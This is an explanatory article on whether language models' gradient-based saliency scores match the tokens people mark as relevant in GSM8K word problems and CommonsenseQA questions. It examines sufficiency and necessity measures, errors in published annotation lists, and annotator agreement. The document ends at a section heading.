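# Do language models use the words people mark as relevant? Comparing human-annotated tokens with model attribution on reasoning questions

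## The measurement and its basic terms

When a language model answers a question, some words in the question influence the answer more than others. Researchers can estimate each word's influence and ask people which words matter to the answer. Comparing the two is a way to study whether the model relies on the words that people consider relevant.

In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) listed the relevant words by hand for 50 arithmetic word problems and 50 commonsense questions, among other material. In one word problem, Cody eats three times as many cookies as Amir, Amir eats 5, and the reader has to work out how many both of them eat together. Cody eats 15, so the answer is 20. The researchers marked "5", "three", "times", "both" and "together" as relevant.

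Suppose a model answers 20. It may have multiplied and added as a pupil would, guessed correctly, or learned the answer during training, since the collection containing the problem has been public since 2021. To show that the model relied on the five marked items, a researcher has to measure how much each one influenced the answer and compare that with the influence of the rest of the text. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the measurement can be trusted.

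### Tokens, saliency scores and written reasoning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word, a group of digits or a punctuation mark. Short, common words such as "three" are usually one token, while rarer words and long numbers break into several. In the 2023 lists, "apiary" appears as "ap" and "iary", "thrice" as "thr" and "ice", and 88,000 as "88" and "000".

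Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The software picks one, often the one with the highest score, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model produces an answer such as 20 in the same way, so the measurement can target the score of a specific token. Wu and colleagues took the token in which the model stated its answer (the first one, if the answer ran over several) and worked out what had influenced its score. Everything before that token counts as input. In their set-up, the input was eight example questions with answers to show the model the format, followed by the cookie problem and whatever the model had already written, such as "the answer is".

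An attribution method gives each input token a number, called a saliency score, for its influence on the output. The 2023 study used gradients, which measure how much the answer's score would change if the numbers representing a token inside the model changed very slightly. Other methods delete or replace words and run the model again. A saliency score applies to one token in one text, for one output of one model, so "three" can score high in the cookie problem and close to zero in the next.

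Models can also write out their reasoning before the final answer, in text called a chain of thought. For the cookie problem, it might be "Cody eats 3 × 5 = 15 cookies, and 15 + 5 = 20." Researchers can get a model to write this text by training it on worked solutions or by prompting it with example answers that include a short explanation. Many newer models write it without being prompted to, because their developers trained them to. The written steps are also made of tokens, so they receive their own saliency scores. They also make the scores for the question's words harder to interpret, because once the model has written "15", it can reach 20 by adding 5 without using "three" or "times" again.

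### The two question sets

The cookie problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had people write the problems and aimed for variety, so that a model could not rely on a few templates. Each problem takes two to eight steps, mostly of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. The text gives nearly everything needed to solve them, except for occasional background facts such as the number of days in a week. One model of the time, with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), solved 20.6% of the test problems after training on solutions with written steps, and 5.2% after training on final answers alone.

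Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built the other set, *CommonsenseQA*, which has 12,247 questions with five answer options each. They started from ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday concepts and the relations between them. A worker might see "river" with "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", and had to write three questions about rivers, each with a different one of the three as its only right answer. The worker then added two more wrong options to each question, one from ConceptNet and one they made up. Workers had to avoid words strongly related to the answer, such as "open" when the answer was "door".

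Answering a CommonsenseQA question therefore depends largely on knowledge that the question doesn't state, so it is harder to say which words matter. In one question, a person uses a parking lot near a roller coaster, and the reader has to say where that person is going. Wu and colleagues marked eight words, including "parking" and "near". Yet "roller coaster" is almost enough by itself to pick "amusement park" over a farm, a business district, a car and an urban area. A model that used only "roller coaster" would answer correctly but match the list of marked words poorly.

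Current models do well on both sets. On GSM8K, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports 97.0% for Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet and Opus models, from the 3.5/4 generation. Much smaller open models come close. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 94.5% for GPT-OSS-20B and 93.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Scores can't rise much above those figures, partly because some of the questions are faulty. In one, a farmer has ten stalls at the start and twenty by the end. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% of their problems had serious errors, but Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) put the share at about 5% in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They also removed faulty questions from fifteen question sets and found that leading models of January 2025 still made mistakes on simple word problems.

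In the original CommonsenseQA study, people scored 88.9% and the best model of 2018 scored 55.9%. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran recent models on 200 of the questions in *General Decision Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both scored 86.5% with no reasoning requested. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 84.5% without written reasoning and 90.5% with it. With only 200 questions, each of the recent models' scores has a margin of error of four to five points, so these models do about as well as people.

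Wang and colleagues argue that accuracy scores like these cannot separate recall of memorised material from reasoning, and one of their experiments gives some support for this. They changed multiple-choice questions so that "none of the above" became the correct option, and accuracy fell by a median of 34.6 percentage points. Adding the same phrase as a wrong option lowered accuracy by about one point. A model that had worked out the answer from the question should have been able to reject the remaining options. The drop suggests that the models got some of the original questions right by recognising the correct option, although a tendency to avoid "none of the above" would also lower the score.

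### Human rationales

In language research, a human rationale is any part of an input that people mark as justifying an answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) traces work with rationales back to Zaidan and colleagues in 2007, when researchers used them to train classifiers. Annotators who sorted texts into categories also marked the passages that justified their choices, and researchers penalised a classifier in training when it departed from the marks. The classifier could then learn more from the same amount of annotators' time. Later, as neural networks made predictions harder to trace, researchers also used rationales to judge explanations of a model's output. *ERASER* brings together seven collections with human rationales for that purpose, one of which covers CommonsenseQA questions.

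### Plausibility, faithfulness and dependence

An explanation of a model's output is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the output. An explanation can have either property without the other, as the cookie problem shows. Suppose the names Cody and Amir triggered an answer the model had memorised from its training data. If an attribution method gave its highest scores to "5", "three", "times", "both" and "together", few readers would object, but the explanation would be unfaithful. High scores on "Cody" and "Amir" would be faithful, even though they would look strange to a reader.

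According to DeYoung and colleagues, agreement with human marks measures plausibility but does not establish that the model relied on the marked words. They point to research on attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a model draws on each token as it processes a text. People sometimes find these weights sensible as explanations even where they do not reflect what the model used. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, and DeYoung and colleagues treat the best way to measure it as an open question.

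Comparing a relevant-token list with a set of saliency scores involves three things that are easy to confuse: the tokens people mark, the scores an attribution method assigns, and what the model depends on.

People mark tokens as relevant based on their judgement of the question, which doesn't depend on any model. That judgement can change, however. When Wu and colleagues listed the relevant tokens of the cookie problem again for another experiment, they included "cookies", which they had left out of the first list.

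Attribution scores are calculated from a particular model, and they vary with the method used. The 2023 study applied four gradient methods to the same models and questions and got markedly different values. The scores explain the model's answer whether or not it is correct. GPT-J, the largest model in the study, solved at most two of the 50 original word problems, so most of its scores on those problems explain wrong answers.

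A model depends on part of its input to the extent that changing that part would change its output. If "four" replaces "three", the right answer becomes 25, so a model that uses the word should change its answer. It should not change its answer if the two eaters get new names throughout. The human list is an imperfect guide to this dependence, even for a model that solves the problem properly. The list omits "Amir", but if "Cody" replaced "Amir" in the second sentence, Cody would have eaten the 5 cookies and the total would be 6⅔. Any solver therefore has to keep track of who ate the 5.

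Agreement is how closely the attribution scores match the list of words people marked, and faithfulness is how accurately those scores reflect the words the model depends on. Agreement helps show whether a model uses the marked words only to the extent that the scores are faithful. Poor agreement could therefore mean that the model works differently from people, or that it works much as they do but the scores misdescribe it.

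## What makes a word relevant to an answer

A word can be relevant to an answer because it is necessary for that answer or because it is sufficient for it. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır et al., 2022) gives the example of "I hate women", which a hate speech detector should flag. The word "women" is necessary here, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should not be sufficient, since most sentences that mention women are harmless. A single importance score for "women" does not separate the two.

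Calling a word in a question relevant to the answer can mean at least four things:

- A person would cite the word when justifying the answer.
- The word belongs to a set of words that is enough to reach the answer without the rest of the question (sufficiency).
- Removing or altering the word changes the answer (necessity).
- A reader needs the word to understand what the question describes.

Wu and colleagues marked the tokens they thought people would consider relevant to reaching an answer. In the word problems these were mostly numbers and operations on them, and in the commonsense questions the researchers used their own discretion. Their criterion is closest to whether someone would cite the word when justifying the answer. The marked words may also be sufficient or necessary for the answer, or needed to understand the question, but that has to be checked for each question.

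### Three word problems

In question 27 of the arithmetic set, Jen plans to visit 3 countries. The supplies cost $400 in total, and the tickets cost 50% more than the supplies, so the tickets cost $600 and the trip costs $1,000. Wu and colleagues marked "3", "400", "50" and "total", but the calculation doesn't use the 3, and the trip would cost the same if Jen visited 5 countries. They didn't mark "more", although the answer depends on it. If the word were "less", the tickets would cost $200 and the trip $600.

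In question 19, Ginger and Amy each start with 100 sweets. Ginger eats 4 a day and Amy eats 3, and the reader has to work out how many more Amy has after two weeks. Amy has 100 − 42 = 58 left and Ginger has 100 − 56 = 44, so the answer is 14. The researchers marked "100", but it cancels out:

$$(100 - 3 \times 14) - (100 - 4 \times 14) = (4 - 3) \times 14 = 14$$

A person who works out both remainders would cite the starting number, 100, but someone who notices that Amy eats one sweet fewer each day for 14 days would not. Whether the number is necessary depends on what replaces it. With 200 sweets each, the answer is still 14, but with 50 each, Ginger runs out on the thirteenth day and Amy has 8 left, so the answer is 8. A researcher who tried only 200 would conclude that the starting number makes no difference.

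Question 35 has the opposite fault, because its list leaves out "chickens", "cows" and "legs", which are all necessary. Farmer Brown has 60 animals, all chickens or cows, with twice as many chickens as cows, and the question asks how many legs they have. He has 40 chickens and 20 cows, so the answer is 80 + 80 = 160. The list contains only "60", "twice" and "together". Someone who saw just those three words might double 60 to get 120, or add 60 and 120 to get 180, but would have no reason to answer 160. Replacing "cows" with "ducks" changes the answer to 120, replacing "legs" with "heads" changes it to 60, and swapping "chickens" and "cows" in the second sentence changes it to 200. Deleting "all together" leaves the answer at 160, although "together" is on the list.

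### Words needed to understand the problem

The lists leave out most of the words that identify who or what the numbers belong to, such as "Amir" in the cookie problem. Research on how people solve word problems also suggests that these words are important. *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems* (Hegarty et al., 1995) reports that unsuccessful solvers plan a calculation from numbers and keywords, while successful solvers plan from a mental model of the situation. *The consistency effect depends on markedness* (van der Schoot, Bakker Arkema et al., 2009) explains that solvers also need other words to build this model, such as the names of the things being compared.

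Another problem in the 2023 set, question 16, shows how leaving out those names can lead to a wrong answer. Richard, Jerry and Robert share 60 cherries. Robert has 30, which is 10 more than Richard, and the question asks how many more Robert has than Jerry. Richard has 20, which leaves 10 for Jerry, so the answer is 20. The marked words are "60", "30", "10" and "more", but only the names show that the 10 has to be subtracted from Robert's 30. A solver who takes "more" as a signal to add gives Richard 40 cherries, so Robert and Richard together have 70, which exceeds the total of 60.

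The rule behind the arithmetic lists therefore selects much the same words as the weaker strategy. All four marked words in the cherry problem could have high attribution scores even if the language model solves it badly. But attention to a keyword does not reveal which strategy a solver is using. Van der Schoot and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 10- to 12-year-olds on problems where the keyword suggested the wrong operation. When the keyword was "more than", the weaker solvers reread the useful parts of these problems for longer and made no more errors than usual. When it was "less than", they made more errors and did not reread for longer. The researchers concluded that weaker solvers can also build a model of the situation, but do so only when the wording is easier.

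### A commonsense question

One CommonsenseQA question is "Where would you go if you didn't feel like baking a cake yourself?" The options are a theater, a refrigerator, a bakery, a grocery store and an oven. Wu and colleagues marked "Where", "go", "didn", "t", "feel", "baking" and "cake".

The list of marked words rightly includes the negation, which is necessary because someone who did feel like baking would go to the oven, or to the grocery store for ingredients. It also rightly omits "yourself", which can be removed without changing the answer. But the answer also depends on the options, and the list contains none of them. If the bakery were not an option, the grocery store would be the best choice, since many grocery stores sell cakes.

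The answer options also affect which words in the question matter. In an example from Talmor and colleagues, a person wants to stand on a river and watch water falling without getting wet, and the options include a bridge and a waterfall. "Without getting wet" rules out the waterfall. If the waterfall were not an option, those words would matter much less.

The reader must also know that bakeries sell finished cakes, which isn't stated in the question. Talmor and colleagues examined 100 CommonsenseQA questions and found that each required an average of 1.75 kinds of commonsense skill, such as knowing where things are found or what they are for. A language model gets this knowledge from training. No input token contains it, so neither a list of marked words nor saliency scores can show it directly. The farm problem similarly omits the number of legs a cow has.

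### Sufficiency and necessity as differences in probability

Researchers measure sufficiency and necessity by giving a model only part of the input and recording how its confidence changes. Let $x$ be the whole question, $R$ the marked words, and $x \setminus R$ the question without them. Let $y$ be the answer the model chooses when it sees the whole question, and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability it gives that answer. DeYoung and colleagues define

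$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid R)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus R)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how necessary the marked words are. A high value means the model loses confidence without them. For sufficiency, a value near zero is good, because it means the marked words alone support the answer about as well as the full question does.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, turn the sufficiency score around so that higher is better, and keep both scores between 0 and 1:

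$$\text{Suff} = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid R)\bigr)$$

$$\text{Comp} = \max\bigl(0,\; p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus R)\bigr)$$

Suppose a model gives "bakery" a probability of 0.90 on the full cake question. With the options still visible, it gives 0.70 on the marked words alone and 0.30 on the unmarked words alone. From these probabilities, sufficiency is 0.20 under DeYoung's definition and 0.80 under Carton's. Comprehensiveness is 0.60 under both.

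These numbers mean little without a baseline, since a model may give an answer a high probability even with no input. Carton and colleagues therefore measure how far the probability falls when the input is empty. If "bakery" got 0.20 with no question at all, the largest meaningful drop would be 0.70. Keeping only the marked words lowers the probability by 0.20, which gives a rescaled sufficiency of about 0.71 (1 − 0.20/0.70). Removing them lowers it by 0.60, which gives a rescaled comprehensiveness of about 0.86 (0.60/0.70).

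Like saliency scores, both measures refer to the answer the model chose, so a set of words can be fully sufficient for a wrong answer. They also describe the marked words as a group, which can be necessary even if no single word in it is. For example, a model might reach "bakery" from "cake" without "baking", or from "baking" without "cake". Only removing both words would then change the answer. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an input feature as relevant if it occurs in at least one minimal sufficient explanation of the prediction, and necessary if it occurs in all of them. The explanations have to be minimal because otherwise any feature could be added to one and count as relevant. "Cake" and "baking" would both be relevant in this sense, but neither would be necessary.

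### How human rationales score

Carton and colleagues found that human rationales, the words people mark as relevant, did not reliably score high on sufficiency or necessity, though one might expect both for a good model if people mark the right words. They tested four kinds of model on six collections of texts, including film reviews, personal attacks on Wikipedia and claims to check against a source. The models ranged from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that was the most accurate of the four overall. In five of the six collections, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler models. Their comprehensiveness, which measures necessity, was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa.

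Individual cases show several causes of low scores. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* appeared in 1997, annotators did not mark the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In another case, a comment contained two personal attacks, but annotators marked only one. The marked attack was fully sufficient (1.0) but hardly necessary (0.001), because the other attack was also enough to classify the comment.

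In a third case, the model was at fault. One sentence described a man sitting on a couch and another said he was lying down. People marked "sits" and "laying", which are all a reader needs to see the contradiction. The model had not learned that sitting and lying down contradict each other, and sufficiency was 0.002. A low score alone therefore can't show whether people marked the wrong words or the model failed to use the right ones.

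Carton and colleagues also removed growing shares of the marked words at random. Sufficiency fell more slowly in the film reviews and the personal attacks, which suggests that many of the marked words repeated the same evidence. It fell faster in tasks where the model had to compare a text with a claim or question, which suggests that the marked words depended on one another. None of the six collections contains arithmetic, but word problems should behave more like the comparison tasks, since "60" in the farm problem is of little use without "twice".

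The sufficiency score is also hard to interpret because a string such as "60 twice together" looks nothing like the text a model was trained on, and the model may respond to the oddness as much as to the missing information. Balkır and colleagues avoid this by filling the gaps with fluent text from another language model. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) instead train the model on marked words as well as full texts, but the model may then learn to guess the answer from which words annotators chose to mark. Carton and colleagues suspect that this explains an accuracy of nearly 100% on one collection, and they suggest that the true value lies between the results with and without the extra training.

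Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, question whether the score measures how informative the marked words are. They applied DeYoung's version to six collections and four small language models. ModernBERT's average score was below zero, meaning the model was, on average, more confident with the marked words alone than with the full text. They also compared the texts with the top and bottom tenth of scores. Models tended to classify the high-scoring texts more accurately, although a high score is supposed to indicate a poor rationale. The difference in accuracy was large for two models and small or absent for the other two.

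Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score mainly reflects the effect of the unmarked words, and propose calling it "contextual impact". But the formula may explain part of the pattern. The score starts from the probability of the correct label on the full text, which is high when the model is right, so it has more room to drop.

### Sufficiency in commonsense questions

The most direct test of marked words on CommonsenseQA is *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019). The researchers showed workers each question with its correct answer and asked them to highlight the words that justified the answer and write a short explanation. They then trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on different parts of this material. They used an early version of CommonsenseQA with three options per question, so guessing would give about 33%.

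| What the model saw, besides the options | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words only | 53.0% |
| Full question only | 63.8% |
| Full question and highlighted words | 70.0% |
| Written explanation only | 84.5% |
| Full question and written explanation | 89.8% |

Given only the highlighted words, the model kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Adding those words to the full question raised accuracy by about six points, even though the question already contained them. The highlighting may have directed the model to the useful parts of the question, or it may have hinted at the answer, which the workers knew when they chose the words.

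Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, argue that sufficiency is the wrong requirement for reasoning tasks. One of the questions asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The highlighted words can't supply the step from eating with friends to having fun, but a worker's written explanation does, by pointing out that a hamburger with friends usually means a good time. The worker wrote that explanation to accompany the question, though, so a model given only the explanation and the options is missing the question and is solving a different task.

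To test this, they trained one model on the written explanations and answer options, and another that also received the question. Adding the question raised accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% on the three-option version of CommonsenseQA, and from 68.6% to 80.8% on the later five-option version. On a task where the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose only from 97.7% to 98.7%. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute this small gain to the instructions for that dataset, which told annotators to write explanations that could stand alone.

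These results concern written explanations, so they do not measure how sufficient marked words are. Rajani's figures suggest that marked words do worse. The argument about missing knowledge also applies more strongly to justification than to sufficiency as the formulas define it. "Didn't", "baking" and "cake" do not justify choosing the bakery to someone who has never heard of one. They may still be sufficient for a model that has learned what bakeries sell, because the formulas test the words together with what the model has learned. But even a model that has learned how many legs cows have can't solve the farm problem from "60", "twice" and "together", because the relations between those words are missing.

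### Using an incomplete list as a reference

A list of relevant words can serve as a reference without being complete. DeYoung and colleagues hold that rationales in general should be sufficient for the prediction but need not include all the evidence. For some datasets in *ERASER*, they had annotators mark all the evidence in at least part of the test set. Without such annotations, they regard the share of human-marked words that an explanation recovers as only a noisy measure of whether the explanation is comprehensive.

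How much the omissions matter depends on the comparison. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether the scores of the marked tokens change when a model writes out its reasoning. That only requires using the same tokens in both conditions, so omitting "legs" does no harm. Superfluous tokens are more of a problem, because a model that rightly ignores them will have a lower average score on the marked tokens. The "3", for example, is a quarter of the list for Jen's trip.

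Leaving relevant words off a list matters when a researcher uses the list to check whether a model relies on the right words. A model that relied on "chickens", "cows" and "legs" in the farm problem would appear to be distracted by irrelevant text if the list omitted them. Omissions also matter more if the listed words are supposed to be enough to answer the question. In *What to Learn, and How*, a model answered 74% of reading-comprehension items correctly from the human-marked text alone, against 68% from the full text. It lost this advantage once about 40% of the marked words were missing, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. In two other collections, the marked text gave an advantage only if it kept more than 90% of its words. By that standard, omitting "legs" from one list is a worse mistake than including "3" in another.

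## How lists of relevant tokens are made, and how reliable they are

The list for the farm problem leaves out "legs" because Wu and colleagues mostly marked numbers and operations in word problems. Some other faults in their lists are plain mistakes, and others arose when they turned words into tokens. Other teams have used crowdworkers, repeated rounds of checking or language models to make such lists, and some have measured how well annotators agree.

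### The rules behind the 2023 lists

Wu and colleagues wrote lists for four sets of 50 questions. These included the word problems, the commonsense questions, and film-review sentences that a model has to classify as positive or negative. As with CommonsenseQA, they chose the relevant words in the reviews at their own discretion, without a fixed rule. For example, they marked "full", "grace" and "hope" in "this is a movie full of grace and, ultimately, hope".

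In the fourth set of questions, a coin starts heads up or tails up, two people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to say whether the same side is still up. The questions all follow one template, so Wu and colleagues used one list for all 50: "tails", "heads", "up", "does", "not", "flip" and "flips". No question mentions both heads and tails. If both people flip the coin, the question contains only three of the seven words.

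Wu and colleagues also reworded the coin questions and the word problems to see whether the saliency scores would change. They added "did" and "flipping" to the list for the reworded coin questions, but the list still lacked some relevant words. In one question, Katheryn "declines to flip the coin", and "declines" is not on the list, although it is the only word that shows she leaves the coin alone. Several other questions use "doesn't" instead of "does not", and "doesn't" is not on the list either.

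Wu and colleagues finalised the lists of relevant tokens before running any model. Someone who had already seen the saliency scores might unintentionally favour high-scoring tokens, which would inflate the agreement between the lists and the scores. Finalising the lists first prevents this bias, though they can still contain other errors.

### From words to tokens

People judge words, but saliency scores belong to tokens, so an annotator has to enter "thrice" as "thr" and "ice", and a car price of $20000 as "200" and "00". A word split this way gets more weight in an average over the list. For example, one problem says that Melanie will be 18 in 10 years and asks in how many years her age will be thrice her present age. The list is "10", "18", "thr" and "ice", so "thrice" makes up two of the four entries.

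The film-review lists show how easily this step goes wrong. One of them has four entries for "tiresome": "tires", "ome", "tire" and "tiresome". The model's software splits the word in only one way, so some of these entries match nothing. Another list splits "beguiling" into "beg" and "iling", leaving out the "u". *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) does this step with software, which marks every token of a word if any part of the word is marked.

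The lists also don't record where a token occurs. In one problem, Martha decides she needs more notebooks and buys 5 more, and the question asks how many more than Joseph she now has. The list contains "more", but only the second and third uses matter to the calculation. When Wu and colleagues plotted the scores from repeated runs of a question, they used the occurrence whose score was furthest from zero, which favours repeated words. "Cookies" occurs three times in the cookie problem, so it has three chances of a high score, while "5" has one.

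### Mistakes in the published lists

The clearest mistake is in the list for question 3 of the arithmetic set. Harold sleeps 10 hours a night, works 2 hours less than he sleeps and walks his dog for an hour. The answer is the free time he has left, 24 − 10 − 8 − 1 = 5 hours. The list contains "5", "2", "twice", "3" and "left", but "5", "twice" and "3" are not in the question. All three are in question 5, about the sizes of a rug, a couch and a chair, so someone probably copied them from there. The list also omits "10", the number the calculation starts from.

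Four more lists contain a word that occurs only in the reworded version of the problem: "winning" in question 43, "younger" in 47, "three" in 49 and "price" in 50. Wu and colleagues had meant to choose tokens that occur in both versions. In question 47, the original says a twin is 7 years "older" than a triplet, and the reworded version says the triplet is 7 years "younger" than the twin, but the list has "younger" for both. Altogether, five of the 50 arithmetic lists include at least one word missing from the original question.

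The other sets have smaller errors. The list for one film review includes "but", which the review doesn't contain, and a CommonsenseQA list has "dpcument" for "document".

The effect of these errors depends on how the software looks up the tokens. If it skips tokens missing from the question, it uses scores for only "2" and "left" in Harold's problem. If it searches the whole input, it may find a "3" in one of the eight example questions, such as the one about 3 cars in a parking lot, and count an irrelevant token as relevant. A few such errors barely change an average over 50 questions, but they can make the result for a single question meaningless. This matters if a researcher wants to know whether a model used the right words to solve that question.

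### Five questions listed twice

In a third experiment, Wu and colleagues ran models 20 times on each of a few questions and made new lists for them. Five of these questions came from the main arithmetic set, so they have two lists each, made by the same team. How far the two lists coincide gives a rough idea of how reliable the marking was. A simple measure is the number of tokens the lists share, divided by the number that appear in either:

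$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlaps below are a calculation from the published lists.

| Question | Main list | Later list | Shared / all | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (Melanie's age) | 10, 18, thr, ice | 18, old, 10, present, age, years | 2 / 8 | 0.25 |
| 23 (James's teeth) | 30, 4, 7, more, percentage | caps, 7, 30, more, drills, 4 | 4 / 7 | 0.57 |
| 29 (Tim's lemons) | 5, 6, decade, year | decade, 5, 6, trees, le, mons | 3 / 7 | 0.43 |
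| 36 (John's pool) | 6, 4, 5, 1 | cost, 5, 6, 1, 4, foot | 4 / 6 | 0.67 |
| 40 (Cody's cookies) | 5, three, times, both, together | times, both, cookies, 5, together, three | 5 / 6 | 0.83 |

The mean is 0.55. The later lists all have six tokens and the main lists have four or five, so the mean would be only 0.73 even if every token on the main lists had appeared again. The drop from 0.73 to 0.55 comes from tokens that Wu and colleagues marked the first time and left out the second.

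All the numbers appear in both lists, so the lists disagree only about words. The later lists drop "thrice", "percentage" and "year". Dropping "thrice" is the most serious loss, because the question about Melanie, who is 8 now and will be three times as old in 16 years, can't be answered without it. The later list instead has "old", "present", "age" and "years". Even one team varied in which words it chose, though numbers are easy to mark consistently.

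Five film reviews also have two lists each, and the mean overlap between the two lists is 0.58. One of the later lists has "forecast" where the review has "foremost", and correcting that error raises the mean to 0.66.

There is no such check for CommonsenseQA, because the third experiment used new questions. But the way tokens were marked did change. Nearly all the main lists include the question word, such as "where" or "what", while none of the five later lists do. If a model's answers depended strongly on "where", the same model would therefore match the main lists better than the later ones.

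### Correcting agreement for chance

The overlap ignores the words that both annotators left unmarked. Counting those as agreement too creates another problem. Most words in a question are unmarked, so two people who marked words at random would still agree about most of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two annotators, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

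Here $p_o$ is the share of words on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how many words each marks. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at chance level, and negative when it is below chance.

The lemon problem has 22 words. Tim grows 5 trees and collects 6 lemons from each tree every year, and the question asks how many lemons he gets in a decade. If every occurrence of a listed word counts as marked, the main list marks 4 words and the later list marks 6, because "lemons" occurs twice. Both mark "5", "6" and "decade", and both leave 15 words unmarked, so they agree on 18 of the 22 words:

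$$p_o = \frac{18}{22} \approx 0.82$$

$$p_e = \frac{4}{22} \cdot \frac{6}{22} + \frac{18}{22} \cdot \frac{16}{22} \approx 0.64$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.818 - 0.645}{1 - 0.645} \approx 0.49$$

The lists agree on 82% of the words, compared with the 64% expected by chance. Correcting for chance agreement gives kappas between 0.15 (Melanie's age) and 0.69 (the cookies) for the five word problems, with a mean of 0.49.

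Annotators can agree on a list that is wrong. Anyone who applied the coin-flip rule would list the same seven words for every question, so kappa would be 1, even though no question contains all seven. Two people who marked only numbers and operations would both miss "legs".

### Highlights by crowdworkers

Wu and colleagues suggest that later studies could find relevant tokens with crowdworkers or with language-analysis software such as spaCy. Rajani and colleagues had already used crowdworkers for CommonsenseQA in 2019. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw the correct answer while they highlighted words and wrote explanations. The five-option version of the resulting dataset, CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), covers 10,962 questions.

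The web page required workers to highlight something and write at least four words before continuing. Rajani and colleagues also deleted explanations that used an uninformative template, such as calling the answer the only obvious option, and had workers redo them. Most of these checks concern the written explanations, and the page accepted any highlight.

Each question had only one worker, so the original data can't show whether a second person would have highlighted the same words. To find out, members of DeYoung and colleagues' team marked 100 of the questions themselves and compared the results. They published similar figures for five other collections:

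| What people marked | Texts compared | Mean kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for or against factual claims | 24 | 0.85 |
| Words showing how two sentences relate | 9,807 | 0.74 |
| Evidence for answers about a passage | 99 | 0.73 |
| Passages showing a film reviewer's opinion | 96 | 0.71 |
| Words justifying a CommonsenseQA answer | 100 | 0.62 |
| Evidence for yes/no answers | 199 | 0.62 |

DeYoung and colleagues call all of this agreement substantial or better. But the mean for CommonsenseQA has a spread of ±0.31, the widest of the six, so agreement varied a lot from question to question. The figures also aren't fully comparable. For the film reviews, the sentence pairs and the yes/no questions, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority vote, which raises the agreement because the vote includes the annotator's own marks. For CommonsenseQA, they compared new marks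 with the existing ones, which is a stricter test.

### How workers and instructions change the marks

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much which words are marked depends on the workers and the instructions. They chose 100 CommonsenseQA questions and 100 film reviews with clear, correct answers, and had three workers mark each one.

The choice of workers made a large difference. When Chiang and Lee accepted Mechanical Turk workers whose clients had approved more than 80% of their past tasks, about 17% of the CommonsenseQA submissions had no marked words, although the instructions warned that such work would be rejected. With a 95% threshold, the figure was about 1.7%, but some workers still marked only the first word or marked words apparently at random. For the rest of the study, Chiang and Lee picked workers by hand after a trial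 task.

They then gave these workers different instructions for the same questions. On average, workers marked 43% of the words in the CommonsenseQA questions when asked for words critical for predicting the answer, and 32% when asked for words that supported the answer. They marked 20% when given the more exact instruction to mark a word only if removing it would make them less confident in the answer. The difference between the two vaguer instructions was not consistent, since workers marked fewer words in the film reviews as "critical" than as supporting the reviewer's opinion.

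For the film reviews, workers agreed most under the removal instruction, and showing them examples of finished annotations did not improve agreement. Most of the film-review results did not hold for CommonsenseQA, where agreement was higher overall. Chiang and Lee suggest agreement was higher because the questions are shorter and because people share common sense more than taste in films. They also chose unambiguous questions, which probably raised agreement too.

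Lists can differ in length even when annotators get the same exact instruction. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, used the same removal instruction as Chiang and Lee on 500 CommonsenseQA questions. Their annotators marked 33% of the words on average, against 20% in Chiang and Lee's study. The two studies used different questions and recruited people differently. Chiang and Lee also showed workers the correct answer, whereas Jakobsen and colleagues asked people to choose an answer first and then justify it. Jakobsen and colleagues argue that people often make mistakes when they explain someone else's choice.

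Jakobsen and colleagues recruited 300 people for these questions, balanced across two age groups and three ethnic groups, so that one person from each of the six combinations marked each question. They found systematic differences between the groups' marks across these questions and two collections of texts expressing opinions. Because each group had only one person per question, a difference on a single question may be individual, and group differences can be seen only in averages over many questions. Still, a list from a few researchers at one university may reflect habits that other people don't share.

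### Rating and revising the marks

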